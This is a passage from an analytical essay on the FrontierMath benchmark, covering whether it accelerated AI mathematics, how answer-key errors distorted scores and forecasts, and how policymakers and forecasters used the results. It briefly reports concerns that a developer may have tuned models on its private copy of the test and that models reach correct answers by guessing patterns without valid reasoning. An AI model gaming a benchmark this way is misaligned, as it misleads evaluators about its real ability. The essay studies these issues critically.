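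Companies also used far more computing power. In its April 2025 announcement of o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI wrote that it had increased both training computation and reasoning at answer time by another factor of ten, and that performance kept improving. The tenfold increase in training probably helped o3 more than FrontierMath's 300 problems did.

Developers also had many other mathematical targets. OpenAI had tracked its models' progress on grade-school problems, the SAT and the hardest American school competitions. Olympiad gold was a more famous goal than FrontierMath, and Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes it as one the entire field had pursued for years. Google's earlier projects included Minerva, a language model for mathematics, and AlphaProof, which writes proofs that a computer can verify.

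The companies also had their own reasons to want models that are good at mathematics. Bubeck argues that mathematics trains a model to reason at length and to find and correct its own errors, because a single mistake ruins the result. OpenAI hopes to carry that skill over to biology and materials science and to build an automated researcher, goals it would have had without FrontierMath.

These causes are partly connected to the benchmark. Companies decide how much to spend on reinforcement learning partly based on its results so far, and o3's 25% on FrontierMath was a startling result. It may have convinced some rivals to spend more, sooner. But OpenAI also announced a record on the ARC-AGI puzzles that day, and its scores on competition mathematics were already close to perfect. Without FrontierMath, the announcement would have been somewhat less impressive, but competitors would still have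 had strong reason to copy OpenAI's approach.

### Did the test change what companies worked on?

No researcher at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic seems to have said publicly that FrontierMath changed the company's priorities. This is weak evidence that it didn't, because companies rarely explain how they divide up their computing power. After the argument of January 2025, OpenAI's staff also had a particular reason not to describe FrontierMath as a target.

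The most detailed public account of OpenAI's priorities comes from Mark Chen, its chief research officer, in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). Every month or two, he and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki rank about 300 projects, and the ranking guides who gets computing power. Chen said that OpenAI does not try to catch up with other labs on benchmarks, and that exploratory research used more computing power than training the models it releases. He also said OpenAI had bet on reasoning more than two years earlier, when the idea was unpopular, which puts the decision in 2023, before FrontierMath existed. He remembered competitive programming as the test his team tracked while it developed reasoning models.

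Chen had an interest in presenting OpenAI as a leader that ignores its rivals, especially a few days after Google had released Gemini 3 Pro. But less than two weeks after the interview came out, OpenAI announced GPT-5.2 and claimed a new record on FrontierMath, so it plainly cared about benchmark results when it wrote its announcements. Chen's date for the bet on reasoning is more persuasive, because o1 came out in 2024 and must have taken time to build.

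A public challenge can draw OpenAI's researchers to a piece of mathematics, even one with little commercial value. Three people at OpenAI spent two months on the Olympiad result, using general-purpose methods. When the First Proof problems appeared, OpenAI spent about a week on them in what Pachocki called a "side-sprint", mostly putting questions to a model that was already in training. Both efforts were tiny next to a research staff of about 500. But three people produced a gold-medal result, so small shifts of effort can matter, even though they are hard to see from outside.

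Howlett describes First Proof as a response to AI companies' "growing fixation" on advanced mathematics as a benchmark for their products. FrontierMath helped make advanced mathematics fashionable, so Howlett's account lends some support to the mathematician J. Polak's fear that FrontierMath would motivate developers. The account doesn't show whether companies did more mathematics because of FrontierMath or used FrontierMath more because they were already doing mathematics.

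Research on how benchmarks direct science supports the general idea that a benchmark can act as a prize. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that benchmarks can influence research priorities and investment because they define what counts as success. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) discusses work by Koch and Peterson, who partly blame narrow benchmarks for the rapid disappearance of several older methods after deep learning took off around 2014. Researchers could reliably raise deep learning scores by building bigger models, so those who needed a record score to publish had little reason to try other methods.

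Koch and Peterson's argument is about academics who need publications, and about the direction of research more than its speed. If it also applies to FrontierMath, we would expect companies to concentrate on getting checkable answers right and neglect clear, reliable proofs. The many confident but wrong proofs in First Proof fit that prediction, although models trained on any test of final answers would probably have the same fault. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes that researchers have only begun to examine how benchmarks shape research communities. Nobody seems to have measured how many months FrontierMath, or any other benchmark, has added or saved.

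If companies took up mathematics to set FrontierMath records, their interest should fade now that the benchmark is nearly saturated. Going by thezvi's list in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, FrontierMath had already disappeared from the launch graphs for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. But OpenAI had released hundreds of new proofs the month before, so its interest in mathematics had not faded. Two or three months is a short time, and open problems may have replaced FrontierMath as the goal. Still, this suggests that companies can easily replace any one mathematics benchmark, in which case not having FrontierMath in 2024 would have mattered less too.

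The public prize remains the most plausible way FrontierMath sped up progress, mainly because the evidence so far would look much the same whether or not it did. Given all the other prizes and motives, the effect was probably small, perhaps weeks, though this is a judgment rather than a measurement.

### Evidence that would move each side

The spreadsheet that Chen described could settle much of this for OpenAI. If he and Pachocki keep old versions, the rankings would show how many mathematics projects OpenAI was running before and after December 2024, how much computing power each received, and whether any had a FrontierMath score as a goal. A rise in mathematics projects soon after the o3 announcement, with FrontierMath as the stated target, would be strong evidence for the critics' view, while a 2023 plan that already set out the same work would be strong evidence against it.

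Google's and Anthropic's plans would be better evidence than OpenAI's of whether wanting a high public score influenced research, because neither company had a private copy of the benchmark. Internal memos from the time might show whether either company moved people into mathematics in early 2025, and why. If the companies were responding to o3 in general, or to the Olympiad, FrontierMath deserves little credit or blame.

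The critics could use a log of OpenAI's FrontierMath runs to detect tuning, but the log alone would not prove that the benchmark sped up AI mathematics. They would also need cases in which one method scored higher on FrontierMath, another scored higher on OpenAI's other tests, and OpenAI chose the first because of its FrontierMath score. If the tests nearly always ranked methods the same way, OpenAI learned little from its private copy of FrontierMath.

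Epoch AI could run a version of that experiment without OpenAI's help. It could rank several openly available models that differ only in how they were trained, first with competition problems and other public tests, then with FrontierMath. If both rankings put the same model first, owning the secret problems would have helped very little. If the public tests often put a worse model first, the critics' account of why the problems were valuable would look much stronger, and Epoch AI could estimate how much better the models chosen with FrontierMath were.

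## What the public learned from the scores

Epoch AI justifies FrontierMath by what it taught people about AI, but many of them first drew the wrong lesson. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a personal opinion piece by someone who works at the European AI Office, says its writer was "really freaked out" when OpenAI announced o3's score of 25% in December 2024. The next day the writer asked Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, what he thought. Glazer was also shocked, and expected o3 to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

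By March 2025 the writer thought they had both overreacted. The public still couldn't easily try o3 but could try o3-mini, which had scored even higher (32%) in OpenAI's own tests. As far as the writer knew, o3-mini could not solve a single Olympiad problem from recent years. On the monthly problems in KöMaL, a Hungarian competition for school students, it did about as well as the best eighth grader in the country, which is impressive for a language model but far from Olympiad gold.

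Part of the gap came from how OpenAI had run the model. Glazer replied that he had the reasoning from o3-mini's high-scoring run. It was extremely long, and in it the model challenged its own steps and often caught its own mistakes. He was fairly sure that ordinary users could not get that performance, so the writer had tested a weaker system than the one that scored 32%. The writer accepted this but still thought the gap came mainly from the kind of problem FrontierMath contains.

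### Right answers without an argument

FrontierMath grades only the final answer, while Olympiad problems require a proof. One KöMaL problem that o3-mini repeatedly failed was to determine whether a grasshopper can land on every positive whole number exactly once, with jump lengths that also include every positive whole number exactly once. The answer is yes or no, so someone could guess it without being able to prove it. Five Hungarian students in eighth and ninth grade solved the problem.

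The answer is yes, and one way to prove it is to build the route in rounds. At the start of each round, we find the smallest number the grasshopper hasn't visited and the smallest length it hasn't used. The grasshopper jumps to some enormous number, makes a jump of the missing length, jumps to a far larger number, and then jumps back to the missing number. We can always choose enormous numbers large enough to avoid repeating a length. The grasshopper eventually visits every number and uses every length.

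FrontierMath problems have answers that are hard to guess, because a program that checks only the answer would give credit for a lucky "yes". But a model can find a very large number without working out why it is right. Suppose the question is how many ways 50 dominoes can cover a board 2 squares high and 50 squares wide. A model can count the ways for boards of width 1 to 5, which gives 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. It can match these to the Fibonacci numbers, in which each term is the sum of the previous two, and submit 20,365,011,074. That answer is correct, but the model has not shown that the pattern continues.

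A pattern can hold for the first few cases and then fail. If you mark points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, one to five points divide the circle into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six points give at most 31, not 32. Mathematicians need a proof to know whether a pattern continues, but a model taking FrontierMath can answer correctly without one if the pattern holds.

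Epoch AI warns in *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, that models may solve problems with numerical answers by brute force despite the designers' efforts to prevent it, so the benchmark might overstate progress in reasoning. The concern applies to other tests too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, cite studies in which models reached correct answers through flawed logic.

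In June 2026, AI systems were still better at finding answers than at writing proofs. The leading model scored 87% on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, but Howlett reported that the best system on First Proof got only six or seven of ten problems right.

### What does 60% mean?

*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* gives two possible explanations for a score of 60% by the next model. The model might have improved from an eighth grader's level at proofs to a ninth grader's. Or o3-mini might already have solved all the unexpectedly simple problems, in which case the new model would be doing something much closer to research. Outsiders couldn't tell which from the score, and they couldn't look at the problems to find out.

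The difficulty tiers did not help readers much in interpreting the scores. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 28% of the hardest problems in the set at the time, only slightly below its overall score. Epoch AI found a much bigger gap between scores on easy and hard problems in its own tests, so readers had two conflicting accounts of what the tiers meant. A mathematician who had written problems for the set added that some answers were much easier to guess than others.

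Epoch AI had hoped that mathematicians would study the sample problems and tell everyone else how hard the test was. The writer found within five minutes that the first sample problem made no sense as printed. It had been public for four months, and apparently nobody had reported the error. The problem's author agreed that a formula was wrong, though he thought models had worked out what he meant. Few mathematicians can have read the samples closely, and the error was an early hint of those that the 2026 audit found.

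### What models could solve if they kept trying

In October 2025 Epoch AI tried to anticipate future progress by counting how many of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 any model had solved at least once. If a model finds the right idea once in thirty attempts, its successor may find it nearly every time.

The gains from doubling the number of runs shrank over 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath, and Epoch AI guessed that the model would never solve more than 50% of the problems, no matter how many runs it had. Earlier experiments had suggested that every doubling adds about the same share of solved problems, in which case enough runs would eventually solve them all.

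Models had solved 165 problems, or 57%, at least once across all recorded runs. Epoch AI estimated that unlimited further runs might add about one percentage point from GPT-5, six from ChatGPT agent and six from all the other models, for a limit of 70%. It knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems but allowed for errors in 10%. By that estimate, about 20% of the problems were sound but beyond the models of the day.

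The audit changes the meaning of that 20%. If a third of the 290 problems, or about 97, had fatal errors and models never got credit for them, then most of the 125 unsolved problems were impossible to get right, and models had already solved 165 of the 193 sound problems, or 85%. This is an extreme assumption, but errors in the answer key probably explain much of the apparent limit on what AI could do.

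For the same reason, GPT-5's failure on ten unsolved problems, even with 100 extra attempts at each, now means less. On the same assumption, about eight of the ten had no answer that the grader would accept. Epoch AI also pointed out that the extra attempts could have missed rare successes. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. GPT-5 made 132 attempts at each problem, which would give it only about a one-in-eight chance of solving a problem like that.

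### Forecasts made on a faulty answer key

The October study also drew on a forecast from Epoch AI's report on 2030. The researchers had fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores so far, and it reached 70% in the first half of 2026. Such a curve has the form

score = *c* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀))),

where *t* is the date, *t*₀ is the date when the score reaches half its maximum, *k* describes how fast it rises and *c* is the maximum. Epoch AI set *c* at 100%. It noted that errors in a benchmark could make a perfect score impossible, but expected this to make little difference because most scores were still low. With a third of the problems unsolvable, *c* would be about 67%, and the curve would never reach 70%.

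AI Digest surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, a period that included the o3 announcement, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. Many of them were junior AI professionals who expected very powerful AI soon. The median forecast in the survey for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports an actual figure of 40.7%. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 22 people gave a similar estimate of 42.4% in response to *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*

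| Expectation | Who held it | What happened | Did errors in the problems matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 would easily win Olympiad gold | Glazer, December 2024 | o3-mini failed on recent Olympiad problems; other models reached gold level in July 2025 | No, they lowered o3's score |
| Best score of 40% at the end of 2025 | Median survey respondent | 40.7% on v1 | Yes, they hid some of the models' ability |
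| 70% on Tiers 1–3 in the first half of 2026 | Epoch AI, autumn 2025 | 51.7% on v1 in April, 87% on v2 in June | Yes, they decide whether the forecast was too high or too low |
| Some Tier 4 problems might last for decades | Epoch AI | Models had solved all of them by September 2026 | Only in part |

Glazer was wrong about o3 but nearly right about AI in general, since Bengio and colleagues report that seven months later several models solved five of the six Olympiad problems. The survey respondents predicted the score almost perfectly, but they may have underestimated the models because the test's highest possible score was hidden. If that maximum was 67%, the best model at the end of 2025 was solving about 60% of the problems it could get credit for.

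Epoch AI's forecast of 70% was too high for the original problems (v1) and too low for the corrected ones. Errors in the v1 problems could account for the whole shortfall, and a score of 70% was probably impossible on that version.

Errors explain less about the Tier 4 scores. In its impact report for 2025, Epoch AI (2026) called the tier largely unsaturated because models had solved only 17 of the 48 private problems by January. Up to 19 of the other 31 were faulty, so the tier looked harder than it was. But at least 12 of the unsolved problems were sound, and models solved those within eight months.

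The scores were also a poor guide to when AI would start producing proofs, which FrontierMath did not require. Epoch AI expected that by 2030 AI would at least be a helpful assistant to mathematicians. It said AI had not yet shown much progress on tasks such as proving a substantial new theorem without help. About a year later, GPT-6 Astra disproved a conjecture that Erdős had made in 1931. This did not contradict Epoch AI's forecast, which it had offered as a minimum.

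### Why the scores were worth having

Epoch AI's best use of FrontierMath was to check developers' claims about their own models. OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini, but Epoch AI got 11% from the version that customers could use. For both o3-mini and o3, customers could get a rough idea of what to expect only from Epoch AI's lower score, and without an outside test the public would have had only the higher ones.

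Epoch AI could also explain what a score meant. Its *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* described the model's record as an improvement on short-answer problems that require deep background knowledge and precise computation. That description is narrower and more useful than "better at mathematics". Google commissioned the evaluation, and Epoch AI kept editorial control.

FrontierMath also let people compare models from different companies. Even *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* said that o3-mini's lead over Anthropic's Claude 3.7 probably reflected a real difference in ability, though it added that it would be "kind of sad" if a contest among companies were all that people got out of a benchmark. The errors had little effect on these comparisons, since Epoch AI found similar rankings before and after the corrections.

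A common objection to tests like FrontierMath is that they cost too much for how long they last. The host of Epoch AI's podcast raised it with two of the organization's benchmark builders, Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski, saying that researchers may spend millions of dollars on a benchmark only to see models saturate it within a year or two.

Burnham answered that "a saturated benchmark is not a problem", because even a test that models solve completely on the day of its release replaces a vague impression of progress with a measurement. He thought it reasonable to compare spending on benchmarks with AI companies' revenue. Adamczewski added that knowing what AI can do becomes more valuable as AI grows more powerful, so the benefits may keep up with the rising costs. He asked people who complain about flawed tests to imagine having none.

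Burnham's argument fits FrontierMath well in one respect. Readers can't tell from a score of 60% which problems a model solved, but at 98% this hardly matters, because the model solved nearly all of them. The result sets a minimum for what AI can do with short-answer mathematics, and another near-perfect score from the next model would add almost nothing. Because most of the problems are secret, people have to trust mathematicians' descriptions of how hard the problems are.

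### Why the scores taught less than they could have

OpenAI's access to the benchmark made its scores harder to trust, as Epoch AI's director admitted. The contributor who commented on how guessable the problems were also thought OpenAI was probably tuning its models on FrontierMath, at least indirectly. He complained that it was exhausting to find out how well a model did on the test, since OpenAI's figure for o3-mini was three times Epoch AI's. Outside checks protect readers from exaggerated claims, but scores this far apart can also leave readers unsure which to believe.

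The errors did more damage to the benchmark as an early warning. The corrected problems behind Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) came out 19 months after the original release. In April 2026, the best models were scored as solving about half of Tiers 1–3 and a little over a third of Tier 4, so a reader might have expected the test to last for years. The public then had an accurate version of the hardest tier for less than three months before Astra almost completed it.

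People could also have learned much of this elsewhere. The Olympiad results of July 2025 showed that AI was improving quickly at mathematics, and anyone could read the problems. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* had called for that kind of evidence. Glazer himself doubted whether keeping FrontierMath private was worth the trouble it caused in explaining results. He suggested collecting about 30 new problems each month, testing all the models at once and then publishing the problems.

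Scores in different fields also rise together. This is either because of some general ability or because companies work on every field at once, and Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) does not settle which. Either way, someone who knew how a model did on other hard tests could have made a fair guess at its FrontierMath score. FrontierMath added to public knowledge only what that guess would have missed, such as a model's particular strength or weakness in mathematics.

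### Who used the scores

The clearest documented use of FrontierMath by a safety body dates from October 2025. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article for policymakers, cited the benchmark as evidence of rapid progress, saying that the best score had risen from about 10% at the beginning of the year to about 25%. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, wrote the article with Clare and Prunkl, the report's lead writers. The report is backed by 30 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD.

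Those numbers seem to come from Epoch AI's tests, because OpenAI had already reported 25% for o3 in December 2024. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-5 scored about 26% in August 2025, almost the same as o3. Epoch AI's separate measurements therefore changed what policymakers read, but probably not the overall message, because Bengio and colleagues also cited gains on two other difficult tests.

Our World in Data (2026), a website that publishes charts on global problems for general readers, also tracks scores on Tiers 1–3, which gives them a much wider audience than Epoch AI's technical pages do. It tells readers that OpenAI funded the benchmark and that OpenAI's models are among those tested, though this doesn't show what readers did with the information.

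Forecasters used FrontierMath, but in the AI Digest survey they were mostly predicting the score itself. Predicting scores well did not help them much in predicting AI's effects on the world. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI concluded that people still need to work out how much they can learn from benchmarks about AI's wider impact.

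There is less evidence that governments used the scores. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 it briefed members of the US Congress, congressional staff and British officials, and did paid consulting for the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office, but it doesn't say whether FrontierMath came up. Ten people who use Epoch AI's work gave testimonials for the impact report, and none mentions the benchmark. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, for example, used Epoch AI's data on computing clusters for a report that informed conversations with senior German policymakers.

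The scores may have had some influence through Epoch AI's general index, which includes FrontierMath among more than three dozen benchmarks. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* forecast, used the index to estimate how fast AI software was improving. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind said that the company was using the method behind the index to understand its unreleased models, and that this supported a wide variety of decisions. That benefit is documented, but it went to an AI developer rather than the public. Removing FrontierMath from the index would also probably have changed little.

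No government or regulator seems to have cited a FrontierMath score as the reason for a decision. One explanation is that mathematical ability is not dangerous in itself, so there is no particular score at which officials would need to act. OpenAI's 2023 framework for severe risks covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and models that act on their own. It did not cover mathematics, so even a perfect FrontierMath score would not by itself have raised a model's risk level.
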